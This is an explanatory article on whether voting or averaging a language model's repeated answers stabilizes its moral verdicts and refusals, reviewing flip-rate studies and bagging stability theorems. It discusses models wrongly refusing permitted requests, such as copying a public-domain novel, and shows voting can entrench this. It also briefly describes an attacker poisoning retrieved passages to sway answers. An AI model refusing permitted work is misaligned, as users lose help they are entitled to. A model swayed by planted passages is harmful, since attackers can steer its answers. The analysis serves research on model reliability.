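# Can inference-time aggregation make a model's values more stable without changing them?

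## What does aggregating a model's answers mean?

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those distributions. Because the fragments are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers. Aggregation means asking the model one question several times, often in varied wordings, and combining the answers into a single output, without changing the weights. Researchers developed the technique mainly to improve accuracy on questions that have correct answers. It is much less clear how aggregation affects a model's values, meaning here the moral verdicts the model gives and the requests it agrees or declines to help with.

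Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write out the first two pages of a novel that may still be in copyright. The user sends the same text ten times, in ten new conversations. The model refuses seven times and writes out the pages three times. Real models do behave like this. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) lists a request for a copyrighted passage that drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones in twenty tries at various sampling settings.

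The model's disposition towards such a request is the probability that it gives a certain kind of answer, in this case a refusal. The term implies no theory about what goes on inside the model. Seven refusals in the ten tries give an estimate of 0.7, but the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) measures tendencies in personal advice the same way, by sampling 20 answers per scenario and having a second model match each answer to one of two opposed courses of action.

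Because the ten requests were identical, the split between seven and three is entirely sampling noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same text. Suppose the user now tries other wordings. The model refuses "Reproduce the first two pages" nine times in ten, but refuses "Could you type out the first two pages for me?" only five times in ten. That difference is a wording effect, a change in the answer caused by rewording the request without changing its meaning.

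Now suppose the novel is old enough that anyone may copy it, so the model ought to help. A model that still mostly refuses, across all reasonable wordings, has a systematic value error, meaning that its typical answer differs from the intended one. Asking more often will not bring the typical answer any closer. Calling this an error assumes a target, as *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) stresses for its own measurements. An exam question has an answer key, but somebody has to decide what the model should do with a borderline request, and people who disagree about copyright will disagree about which of the model's ten answers were mistakes.

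### The procedure

In its general form, aggregation over wordings takes four steps.

1. Draw several perturbed queries from the user's question, that is, versions of it altered in wording, spelling, order or framing. The rule for drawing them is the perturbation distribution.
2. Put each query to the model in a fresh conversation, so that no answer can influence another.
3. Sort the answers into kinds, such as "refuses" and "helps", or read a number off each one.
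4. Combine the results into one output.

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tries two rules for perturbing text. One has a language model paraphrase the text while keeping its meaning. The other introduces swapped letters and typos in about one word in twenty. A rule may also return the original text every time, in which case the procedure amounts to giving the model the same prompt repeatedly.

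How answers are sorted into categories can decide the result. Two refusals rarely match word for word, so someone has to decide that they count as the same answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat a single response as one draw of a random variable and describe a model by the share of draws that fall under each outcome. They mapped responses to outcomes by hand, and they warn that the mapping adds its own uncertainty. In the case of Larsen's copyrighted passage, the model's twenty answers were ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers, so refusal wins if the three kinds are counted separately. If partial answers count as help, the result is a tie at ten each, and if they count as refusals, refusal wins seventeen to three.

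### Averaging and voting

Let *x* be the user's question, *Q* a perturbed query drawn from it, and *A* the model's answer to *Q*. *A* is random because *Q* is drawn at random and because the model samples its answer.

Sometimes the answer is a number: a rating of how wrong an act is, say, or simply 1 for a refusal and 0 for help. The mean response is then the expected value over both sources of randomness,

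*m*(*x*) = E[*A*],

and averaging estimates it by adding up the answers and dividing by how many there are. When the answers come in kinds, let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that an answer falls under kind *c*. The modal answer is the kind with the highest probability,

mode(*x*) = the *c* for which *p*(*c* | *x*) is largest,

and voting estimates it by picking whichever kind turned up most often. With only two kinds, the modal answer depends entirely on which side of one half the mean response falls. Taubenfeld and colleagues use this as their test of whether a model leans the same way as the people they surveyed.

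Averaging outputs a score or a probability, while voting outputs one winning answer. For the novel, averaging gives 0.7, and the chatbot needs a further rule to turn that number into an action. The rule "refuse if it is above 0.5" gives the same result as a vote, while "refuse if it is above 0.2" makes the system more cautious using the same answers. Voting gives "refuse" directly, and the system can then send the user any one of the refusals it collected.

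A vote also discards information, because a kind of answer that wins with 51 percent of the vote looks the same as one that wins with 99 percent. The same choice arises when language models grade text. A grading model assigns a probability to every possible score, so the grade can be either the most likely score or the mean. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the mean because the most likely score hides the shape of the distribution, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also favors the mean.

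But the mean can also be odd for moral questions. For example, a model rating an act from 1 (plainly wrong) to 5 (plainly fine) might give a 1 in 40 percent of its answers, a 4 in 30 percent and a 5 in 30 percent. The most common answer is "plainly wrong", but the mean is 3.1, which is close to neutral even though the model never gave a neutral answer.

### Bias and variance

How much can averaging help? Let *t* be the target, the answer the model ought to give, expressed as a number. The expected squared error of a single answer splits into two parts:

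E[(*A* − *t*)²] = (*m* − *t*)² + E[(*A* − *m*)²]

error = bias² + variance

This follows from writing *A* − *t* as (*A* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*) and squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero because *A* − *m* does. "Bias" here means only the distance between the mean response and the target, which need not involve prejudice.

Suppose the novel is in copyright and the model should refuse, so *t* = 1. The mean response is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. They add up to 0.30, which is also the chance that a single answer is wrong. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth, 0.021, so the expected squared error of the average is 0.111. With a thousand answers, the error is barely above 0.09. More answers can't bring it below 0.09, because they don't change the mean response.

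The variance of 0.21 includes the effect of wording. If half of the perturbed queries resemble the wording that gets nine refusals in ten and half resemble the politer wording that gets five in ten, then 0.17 of the variance is sampling noise (the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.04 comes from the wording. Repeating one fixed text removes only the sampling noise. A user who sent the politer wording a thousand times would get a steady average of about 0.5, well below the mean response of 0.7 across wordings. This is the reason for varying the queries. The mean response therefore depends on the perturbation distribution as well as the model, and may change if the rule for rewording changes.

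In statistics textbooks, the randomness in this identity usually comes from repeatedly training the model on fresh data, and the variance measures how much its predictions differ. Hägele and colleagues instead fix the model and vary only the input and the sampling, which is the sense that matters for aggregation. The algebra holds for any source of randomness. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies it to one fixed prediction compared with human answers that differ from person to person. No predictor can remove that variance because it lies in the population, but averaging can remove variance in the model's own answers.

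### Related procedures

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have combined answers in several ways, and the arguments for one do not automatically carry over to another.

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". Bagging draws *N* cases at random with replacement from a training set of *N* cases, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a model to this sample, repeats the process many times, and combines the models' predictions by averaging numbers or taking a vote on classes. Bagging is a training method, but it matters here because much of the theory concerns it, including the guarantee in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) that removing one training example seldom changes a bagged prediction much.

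Self-consistency does not change how a model is trained. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give a model one fixed prompt, sample several written chains of reasoning, and take the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. They call this a "self-ensemble" because a single model supplies all the votes. They note that the method needs a fixed set of possible answers.

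Test-time augmentation comes from image recognition, where a program classifies several cropped, flipped or rescaled copies of a picture and averages the predictions. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) describes it as common practice in that field. Kozodoi and colleagues apply it to language models, using paraphrases instead of altered pictures and a vote instead of an average. Their version also samples each answer at random, so it combines the variation that self-consistency relies on with variation in wording. The four-step procedure above applies this version of test-time augmentation to questions of value.

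A model ensemble uses several different models. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by when the models are combined: a router can pick one model before any of them answers, the models can pool their probabilities for each fragment of text as they write, or a program can combine their finished answers. Merging the weights of several models is different because it produces a new model. How much an ensemble can gain depends on error correlation, the tendency of its members to be wrong on the same questions.

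| Procedure | What it varies | What it combines | New training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | The training data | Predictions of many models, each fitted to its own resample | Yes |
| Self-consistency | The reasoning path | One model's final answers to one fixed prompt | No |
| Test-time augmentation | The input | One model's answers to altered versions of the input | No |
| Model ensemble | The model | Outputs of several different models | No, if the models already exist |

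### Why do it, and what might go wrong

Aggregation is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see or change its weights, but it can send a question nine times instead of once. Aggregation needs only the model's answers, so it requires no training or new data, and whoever sets it up can quickly switch it off. The extra calls to the model cost users money or make them wait longer. Still, aggregation looks like an easy fix for someone who is content with a model's values on the whole and bothered only by its inconsistency.

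Aggregation is meant to make a model stable, so that a small change in the input changes the output only a little. But a program that refuses every request is perfectly stable. Whether steadier answers are also better depends on which way the model already leaned, and voting and averaging have different effects when it leaned the wrong way. Suppose the novel in the earlier example is one that anyone may copy, so that the target is now 0 and every refusal is a mistake. A single answer is wrong with probability 0.7. Averaging many answers reduces the expected squared error from 0.70 to 0.49. A majority vote over 25 independent answers comes out as "refuse" about 98 times in 100, so a model that used to help three users in ten now helps almost none of them. Breiman showed that, for models fitted to independent training sets, averaging predictions never raises the expected squared error, while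 voting can make a poor classifier worse. Bagging uses resamples of a single training set, so the guarantee for averaging does not fully carry over to it, and it can slightly worsen a method that was already stable. Shanmugam and colleagues make a related point about images, where combining predictions can raise overall accuracy and still turn many correct labels into wrong ones.

It is also unclear whether the steadier answers are still the model's own. If the novel is still in copyright, the vote has produced the result its designer wanted without changing the weights. But the system now refuses 98 times in 100, while the model alone refused 70 times. The model's three compliances in ten might be noise around a settled "no", in which case the vote was right to remove them. They might instead be part of how the model treats borderline requests, as a person might occasionally bend a rule,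 in which case the vote has replaced the model's policy with a stricter one. A seven-to-three split is consistent with both interpretations.

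## How much do the values that models express vary?

Most studies of this variation report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model's answer changes when something about the question changes. Flip rates are easy to misread because a model that samples its answers will sometimes flip when nothing has changed. If the verdict on a dilemma changes 8 percent of the time when the dilemma is reworded, and 8 percent of the time when a researcher resends the original text, the rewording has had no visible effect. A flip rate therefore needs a re-run baseline, which is the flip rate for resending the unaltered text, counted in the same way.

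The amount of variation reported depends heavily on how it is counted. If a model gives its usual verdict 97 percent of the time on every dilemma, whatever the wording, one new answer will differ from the usual one in 3 percent of cases. A set of three answers will include a disagreement in about 9 percent of cases, a set of ten in 26 percent, and a set of twenty in 46 percent. Researchers use all four measures, often under similar names, so their percentages can't be compared without checking what each one counts.

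### Asking the same question again

Frontier models rarely change their verdict when asked the same moral question again. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They put each dilemma to twelve models ten times at temperature 1.0. (At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and higher values give less likely pieces more of a chance.) On 82 percent of the cases, the median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. A panel of 25 physicians was far more divided. On 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of them agreed on a recommendation. How often the models changed their recommendation on a case did not correspond to how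 much the physicians disagreed about it.

Newer models may be steadier still. When Chandak and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it reached near-perfect agreement on 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. Although both versions were steady on most cases, their majority recommendations differed on six.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found similar consistency in five frontier models. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios three times, and its verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of them, depending on the model and its settings. Three of the models ran at temperature 0, so users would probably see more variation.

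Small models are much less predictable. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on two tasks. The first was a 40-item questionnaire in which the model rates, on a six-point scale, how closely it resembles a described person, and the second was a set of 1,613 scenarios that force a choice between two options. Each model answered every question ten times, and a question counted as flipped if even one answer differed from the rest. GLM4-9B flipped on every questionnaire item and on none of the scenarios. Llama-3-8B flipped on 77.5 percent of the items and 29.3 percent of the scenarios, while Mistral-7B hardly flipped on either. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options explains part of the gap between the two tasks, since a six-point scale allows more variation than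 a binary choice. The measured instability of a model's "values" therefore depends a good deal on the form of the question.

### Rewording the question

The largest test of wording is in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. A verdict can blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, and a fifth category means no verdict.

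A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three made surface changes: they dropped a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two changed how the narrator told the story. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a remark that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and judged that all kept the central conflict.

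GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged the posts at temperature 0.4. Each model judged every original three times, giving 35,268 baseline judgments in total, and the models made another 129,156 judgments on the altered versions. A flip is a verdict on an altered version that differs from the most common of the three verdicts on the original.

Surface changes flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. The models' self-disagreement, the share of posts on which the three baseline runs failed to match, ranged from 4 to 13 percent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface flips fall largely within the noise. But the two figures count different things, because three runs have more opportunities to disagree than one new answer does. Suppose a post draws only two different verdicts, with probabilities *p* and *q*. Three runs then disagree with probability 3*pq*, while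 a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability *pq*(1 + 4*pq*). The second number is always between one third and two thirds of the first. Applying that range to each model gives a fairer baseline:

| Model | Three runs disagree | Flips to expect from a fourth run | Flips after surface changes | Flips after viewpoint changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
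| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

DeepSeek's verdicts flip after trivial edits about as often as they would if the same prompt were re-run. For GPT-4.1, noise accounts for at most 2.6 points of the 7.3-point flip rate, so trivial edits do seem to change some of its verdicts, though only a few in a hundred. Roughly as many verdicts moved one way as the other.

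Flips were also more common on posts where a model gave mixed verdicts when asked repeatedly, with a predicted rate roughly double that for posts with nearly uniform verdicts. Across all eleven kinds of alteration, 42 percent of flips did not change whether the narrator was blamed or cleared. For instance, some moved from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is".

Chandak and colleagues used the same measure for rewordings and re-runs, which makes theirs the cleaner comparison. They reworded the phrases in each clinical case that express values, such as a patient's stated wishes, at five strengths, changing from a fifth of the words to all of them. Three frontier models answered each version ten times. The average flip rate stayed below 9 percent at every strength, against 3 percent for re-runs of the original, and a rank test found no difference between the pooled rewordings and the re-runs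 (*p* = 0.58). The test doesn't rule out an effect, because if a few rewordings flipped the answer and most did nothing, the average would rise but the ranks would barely change. The models did respond to what the phrases meant, since the flip rate rose to 23 percent when the researchers reversed a phrase's meaning, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other.

Madur also tested paraphrases, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to conclude much, since the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

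A model can give the same answer every time a question is repeated and still change its answer when the question is reworded. When Du and colleagues repeated questionnaire items word for word, Mistral-7B never changed its answers. After they made small changes to the prompts, its answers matched the originals only about 21 percent of the time.

### Changing the viewpoint or the format

In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, retelling a Reddit post from another viewpoint flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts, a much higher rate than any baseline in the table. Overall, verdicts shifted from blaming one party toward blaming everyone or no one.

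Third-person retellings flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts, but first-person retellings flipped 21.3 percent even though the original posts were already in the first person, so "viewpoint" is a slightly misleading name for what changed. The first-person version mainly removed the forum's idiom, replacing the usual "AITA" with "Am I at fault?" One possible explanation for the flips is that the idiom prompts a model to judge as the forum's members do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also warn that a retelling can alter how much agency or intent a person seems to have, which is morally relevant, so it is debatable whether a retold post is still the same question.

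Changing the task format also flipped verdicts on 100 posts whose text stayed the same. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which a developer normally writes, flipped 22.5 percent. GPT-4.1 had the lowest self-disagreement of the four models, but moving the instructions flipped its verdict on 39 percent of the posts. A third variant sent the post without instructions, and another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts. In that variant, 55 percent of verdicts flipped.

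These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 7.5 percent for surface changes, because the sample for the format tests contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the most stable. A balanced sample will therefore show more flips whatever the cause. Sorting free-form replies is also error-prone, and two human annotators agreed on only 66 percent of them. But neither problem easily explains the direction of the change. In the full format study, which included altered posts, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of their answers under the standard format and in 9.2 percent of their free-form replies.

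Turning on a model's reasoning mode had a smaller effect. Madur compared each model's majority verdicts in instant and thinking modes, and found that they differed on 1 to 9 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model. That is close to the variation between re-runs, so some of the difference may be noise.

The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the content of the dilemma does. Llama-3-8B tended to pick whichever option came second. When Du and colleagues shuffled the options, the model's choices of action matched its original ones only 44.6 percent of the time.

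### Refusals and temperature

Refusals vary too, though the evidence comes mostly from small models. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the twenty replies did not all get the same label.

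That count combines replies generated at different temperatures. When all five replies to a request were generated at the same temperature, their labels differed for an average of 7.8 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.0. The share rose from 5.1 to 23.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.9 to 12.6 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

At temperature 0, a model's replies to the same request should in principle be identical, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to only 17.6 percent of the requests. One likely cause is rounding in parallel computation, which can tip a model towards a different token. The labelling model also adds noise. It gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five replies were identical. The measured variation also depends on the choice of labels. On average across all temperatures, 24.9 percent of requests received mixed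 labels, but only 11.4 percent did when partial refusals were counted as refusals. For more than half of the unstable requests, then, the replies varied only between full and partial refusals.

The instability was concentrated in a few kinds of request. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 80 percent of its replies share a label. Copyright was the least stable category Larsen tested, with 89 percent of its 112 requests unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen suggests that replies vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

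*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how often models fail rather than how often they change their answer. The method, APST, is modeled on stress tests for electronics. It sends the same prompt many times and treats each reply as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure. Estimating that probability amounts to estimating a disposition. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, with up to 100 replies per prompt.

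Temperature had little effect on the failure rate in three of the four models. In the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, failures fell from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and gibberish made up 6.1 of the 7.8 points at temperature 0, so the drop doesn't show that the model became safer. In a separate calibration run on Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose from 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at 1.0.

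Together, the two studies suggest that temperature mostly changes how much a model's answers vary, and changes their average much less. This reading is tentative because the studies used different prompts and mostly different models. If it is right, lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent but not much safer. A request that gets a harmful reply at temperature 0 will usually get the same reply when it is repeated.

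### Swing and rigidity

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that a model's answers vary around a fixed centre. They call this variation "swing" and define it as oscillation across repeated queries under fixed settings. Elsewhere in the paper they also use the word for reactions to small changes of wording, so the term doesn't separate sampling noise from wording effects. They use "rigidity" for a model's tendency to return to particular stances on values across prompts and to resist surface-level correction.

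Zhang and colleagues' first evidence for both inconsistency and rigidity comes from a task in which a model predicts the emoji that goes with a tweet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each item five times at temperature 0.2 and gave inconsistent answers to over half of the items. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted each model's accuracy from its consistency, meaning how often it repeated its most frequent answer. The gap was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as a sign of rigidity.

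This is weak evidence about values. Predicting a stranger's emoji is a task with correct answers, and a model can be consistently wrong at it for the same reasons it can be consistently wrong about geography. The task also included no attempt to correct the models, so it can't show that they resist correction.

In the main experiment, which is more relevant, Zhang and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and set each question in 625 described situations with varying economic and social pressures. They converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as tradition and achievement. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less spread in their scores than any national group of human respondents. This supports the idea of a centre, but the centre moved. Pressure from social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values,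 and pressure from social hierarchy shifted six. In a later test on two small models, prompting alone produced what the researchers count as a meaningful shift in most of the 20 combinations of model and value. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that rigidity leaves a model largely unaffected by interventions at inference time. The results fit better with a centre that is stable within one framing and moves when the framing changes.

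### Choices that don't fit together

A model can answer each question consistently and still contradict itself across related questions. For example, if it prefers a modest gain in religious freedom to some fixed benefit, it should also prefer a large gain to that benefit. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each consisting of seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair, at temperature 0 and with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. A model passes on a given ladder and outside statement if the rate at which it chooses the ladder's version never falls as the versions become more desirable.

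Pass rates averaged 59.5 percent across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1 percent for a GLM-4.5 base model, which had only been through the first stage of training, to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two rungs directly, though, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time.

The test is strict, since a single reply out of twenty can produce a dip that fails the whole ladder, and most of the curves did rise overall. Still, noise is unlikely to be the main explanation for the failures. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models mostly made the same choice in nearly all twenty trials, whereas noise would have split their choices. The failures also clustered by subject, with models doing much worse on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of life and species. Repeating any one of these comparisons would mostly confirm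 the choice the model had already made. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3 to 58.2 percent in the smallest, but lowered it in GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

### Which variation could averaging remove?

None of these experiments tested whether combining answers would make values more stable, so we can only infer the effect of averaging from the kind of variation they found. Repeated sampling would average out sampling noise, but frontier models show little of it in their moral verdicts, so voting would add little stability. Small models show more sampling noise, especially on borderline requests. Surface edits also act much like noise, at least on the Reddit dilemmas. Their effect is a few points above the baseline and has no consistent direction, so averaging over many such edits should remove most of it.

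Viewpoint, task format and option order push answers in a particular direction, and would do so again on the next run. An average over several framings therefore depends on the share of answers from each framing. If the answers on the Reddit posts were half standard-format and half free-form, the four models would blame the narrator alone in 23.7 percent of them. With three standard answers for every free-form one, the figure would be about 31 percent. Collecting more answers would make either figure more precise but give no reason to prefer one mix over the other.

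## What does stability theory guarantee?

Breiman proposed bagging as a remedy for unstable methods. A decision tree, for example, classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and changing a few training cases can change the questions. Bagging averages over those changes. Across eleven data sets, it cut the misclassification rate of decision trees by 6 to 77 percent. In a simulation, Breiman also tested bagging on linear regressions that a program built by adding up to 30 variables one at a time. Bagging could reduce the error of regressions that used only some of the variables, because changing a few cases can change which variables the program adds. It increased the error of regressions that used nearly all of them, because the method was already stable.

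Those results concern accuracy. Breiman gave no general bound on how much bagging stabilizes predictions. Soloff and colleagues later proved one for any learning algorithm whose predictions stay within fixed limits.

### The bagging theorem

Take a data set of *n* cases and an algorithm that predicts a number between 0 and 1. Let *f* be its prediction for some new case after training on all the data, and let *f*₋ᵢ be its prediction after training without case *i*. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every data set of size *n* and every new case,

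share of cases *i* with |*f* − *f*₋ᵢ| > ε is at most δ.

A change counts only if it is larger than ε, and δ limits the share of cases that can cause such a change. For instance, if an algorithm is (0.1, 0.05)-stable on 1,000 cases, at most 50 of them can each move a given prediction by more than 0.1. For an algorithm that uses random numbers, the definition averages the probability of a large change over the *n* cases.

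Call each random sample on which bagging trains the algorithm a bag, and let *p* be the chance that any given case enters a bag. If each bag holds *k* different cases, *p* is *k*/*n*. With Breiman's sampling rule, *p* is about 0.63. Soloff and colleagues proved that the average over all possible bags is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

δε² ≥ 1/(4(*n* − 1)) · *p*/(1 − *p*).

The theorem makes no assumptions about how the algorithm works or where the data came from, so it holds even if an adversary chose the data. The right-hand side shrinks as the data set grows and as the bags get smaller.

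The proof is short. Let *y*ᵣ be the prediction from bag *r*, let *ȳ* be the average over all bags, and let *ȳ*₋ᵢ be the average when case *i* is missing from the data. Removing case *i* has the same effect as averaging only over the bags that happen not to contain it, and a bag leaves it out with probability 1 − *p*. Therefore

*ȳ* − *ȳ*₋ᵢ = E[(*ȳ* − *y*ᵣ) · 1(*i* not in *r*)] / (1 − *p*),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

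If *K* cases each shift the average by more than ε, the sizes of their shifts add up to more than *K*ε. By the formula above, this total also equals 1/(1 − *p*) times the covariance between the prediction from a random bag and a signed count of the *K* cases that the bag leaves out. Each omitted case counts as +1 or −1, with the signs chosen so that the shifts don't cancel.

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The prediction's standard deviation is at most 1/2, because the prediction lies between 0 and 1. The tally's is about √(*Kp*(1 − *p*)), because the presence of one case in a bag has almost no bearing on the presence of another. This gives

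*K*ε ≤ √(*Kp*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − *p*)).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the theorem, except with *n* in place of *n* − 1. The difference arises because cases are slightly dependent when every bag has the same size. A number between 0 and 1 has limited variance, so it can't depend heavily on many separate cases at once.

No general guarantee for bagging could be more than about three times as strong as this one, because Soloff and colleagues constructed an algorithm whose bagged version would violate it. They also ran simulations with 10,000 bags, each containing half the data. With 500 training cases, bagging made logistic regression and deep regression trees far more stable, and the bagged versions met the bound. With 1,000 cases, logistic regression was already stable and bagging made little difference.

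Stability is very hard to establish by testing, so a guarantee that follows from the procedure itself is useful. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2025) cites a proof by Kim and Barber that no assumption-free test can certify stability much better than chance. Suppose a tester has only as much data as one training set, sets δ to 0.1, and accepts a 5 percent risk of certifying an unstable algorithm. By the formula that Soloff and colleagues quote, the test would recognize a stable algorithm less than 6 percent of the time.

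### From training cases to retrieved passages

The theorem is about removing one of *n* training cases. Rewording a question leaves the language model's training data unchanged, so the theorem does not cover it. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (Ma and Sun, 2026) extends the theorem to removing one input feature, such as one column in a table of patient measurements, but does not cover rewording either. It proves that averaging over learners trained on random subsets of the features improves stability, and that smaller subsets improve it more. But the method still trains a new learner for each subset.

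However, the proof requires only a rule that takes a list of items and a question and returns a number between 0 and 1, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn. A language model with fixed weights is such a rule if it reads a list of passages before answering and a refusal counts as 1 and help as 0. The theorem then applies literally, with passages in place of training cases.

Suppose the chatbot from the novel example retrieves 40 passages about copyright policy. Each time, it reads a random 20 of them in random order, then refuses or helps. Here *n* is 40 and *p* is 1/2, so the average refusal rate over all subsets is stable whenever δε² is at least 1/156. The table shows how many of the 40 passages could each shift the refusal rate by a given amount if someone deleted them one at a time. The last column repeats the calculation for subsets of 10.

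| Shift in refusal rate | Passages that can cause it, reading 20 of 40 | Passages that can cause it, reading 10 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | at most 25 | at most 8 |
| 0.2 or more | at most 6 | at most 2 |
| 0.3 or more | at most 2 | none |
| 0.4 or more | at most 1 | none |

Smaller subsets give a stronger guarantee, but the model then decides after reading only a quarter of the guidance, and its average answer may differ from the one it would give after reading everything. The theorem limits how much the average changes when a passage is removed, but it doesn't limit this difference.

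The guarantee is also an average over the removed items, so one passage can still have a large effect even though most can't. Suppose the chatbot refuses whenever a particular passage appears and otherwise always helps. Half of the subsets contain that passage, so the refusal rate is 0.5, and it falls to 0 when the passage is removed. Soloff and colleagues proved that removing a single item can never shift the averaged output by more than *p*, and that no smaller limit holds for every algorithm. The "none" entries in the table come from this upper limit, since with 10 passages out of 40 no deletion can shift the rate by more than 0.25.

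Liang and Barber draw the same distinction for learning algorithms in general. Privacy research usually requires that no data point have much influence, while weaker definitions of stability require this only of a randomly chosen point. Average influence is a reasonable measure if passages go missing by accident. But someone who plants a passage to change the answer will write the most influential one they can, and only the limit of *p* helps against that.

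*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a system built for that threat. In its default setup, the system retrieves eight texts, one of which an attacker has poisoned, and draws several subsets of three. It combines numerical representations of the subsets before generating an answer, so the theorem does not apply. If it instead averaged yes-or-no answers, the poisoned text could shift the average by up to 3/8. The guarantee for random deletions would also be weak, because with only eight texts, as many as four could each shift the average by 0.2.

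These figures assume an average over every possible subset, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 passages from 40. A real system would draw *B* of them at random. Soloff and colleagues show that this raises ε by at most √((2/*B*) ln(4/δ′)) and δ by at most δ′, where δ′ is an extra allowance for an unlucky draw. With δ′ at 0.05, the increase in ε is at most 0.09 for 1,000 subsets and 0.59 for 25. The sampling error will often be smaller in practice, but 25 calls to the model are too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

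### A bound for rewordings

A simpler bound covers rewording. Let *h*(*q*) be the model's average answer to the exact text *q*, as a number between 0 and 1. Let *P*(*q*) be the probability that the perturbation rule produces *q* from a user's question *x*, and let *P*′(*q*) be the probability that it produces *q* from a different question *x*′. The mean response to *x* is the sum of *P*(*q*)*h*(*q*) over all texts, so

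*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′) = Σ [*P*(*q*) − *P*′(*q*)] *h*(*q*).

This difference is largest if the model always answers 1 to the texts that *x* is more likely to produce and 0 to all the others. Even then it only equals the total excess of *P* over *P*′ on those texts. Statisticians call that quantity the total variation distance, TV, and it gives the bound

|*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′)| ≤ TV(*P*, *P*′) = 1 − Σ min(*P*(*q*), *P*′(*q*)).

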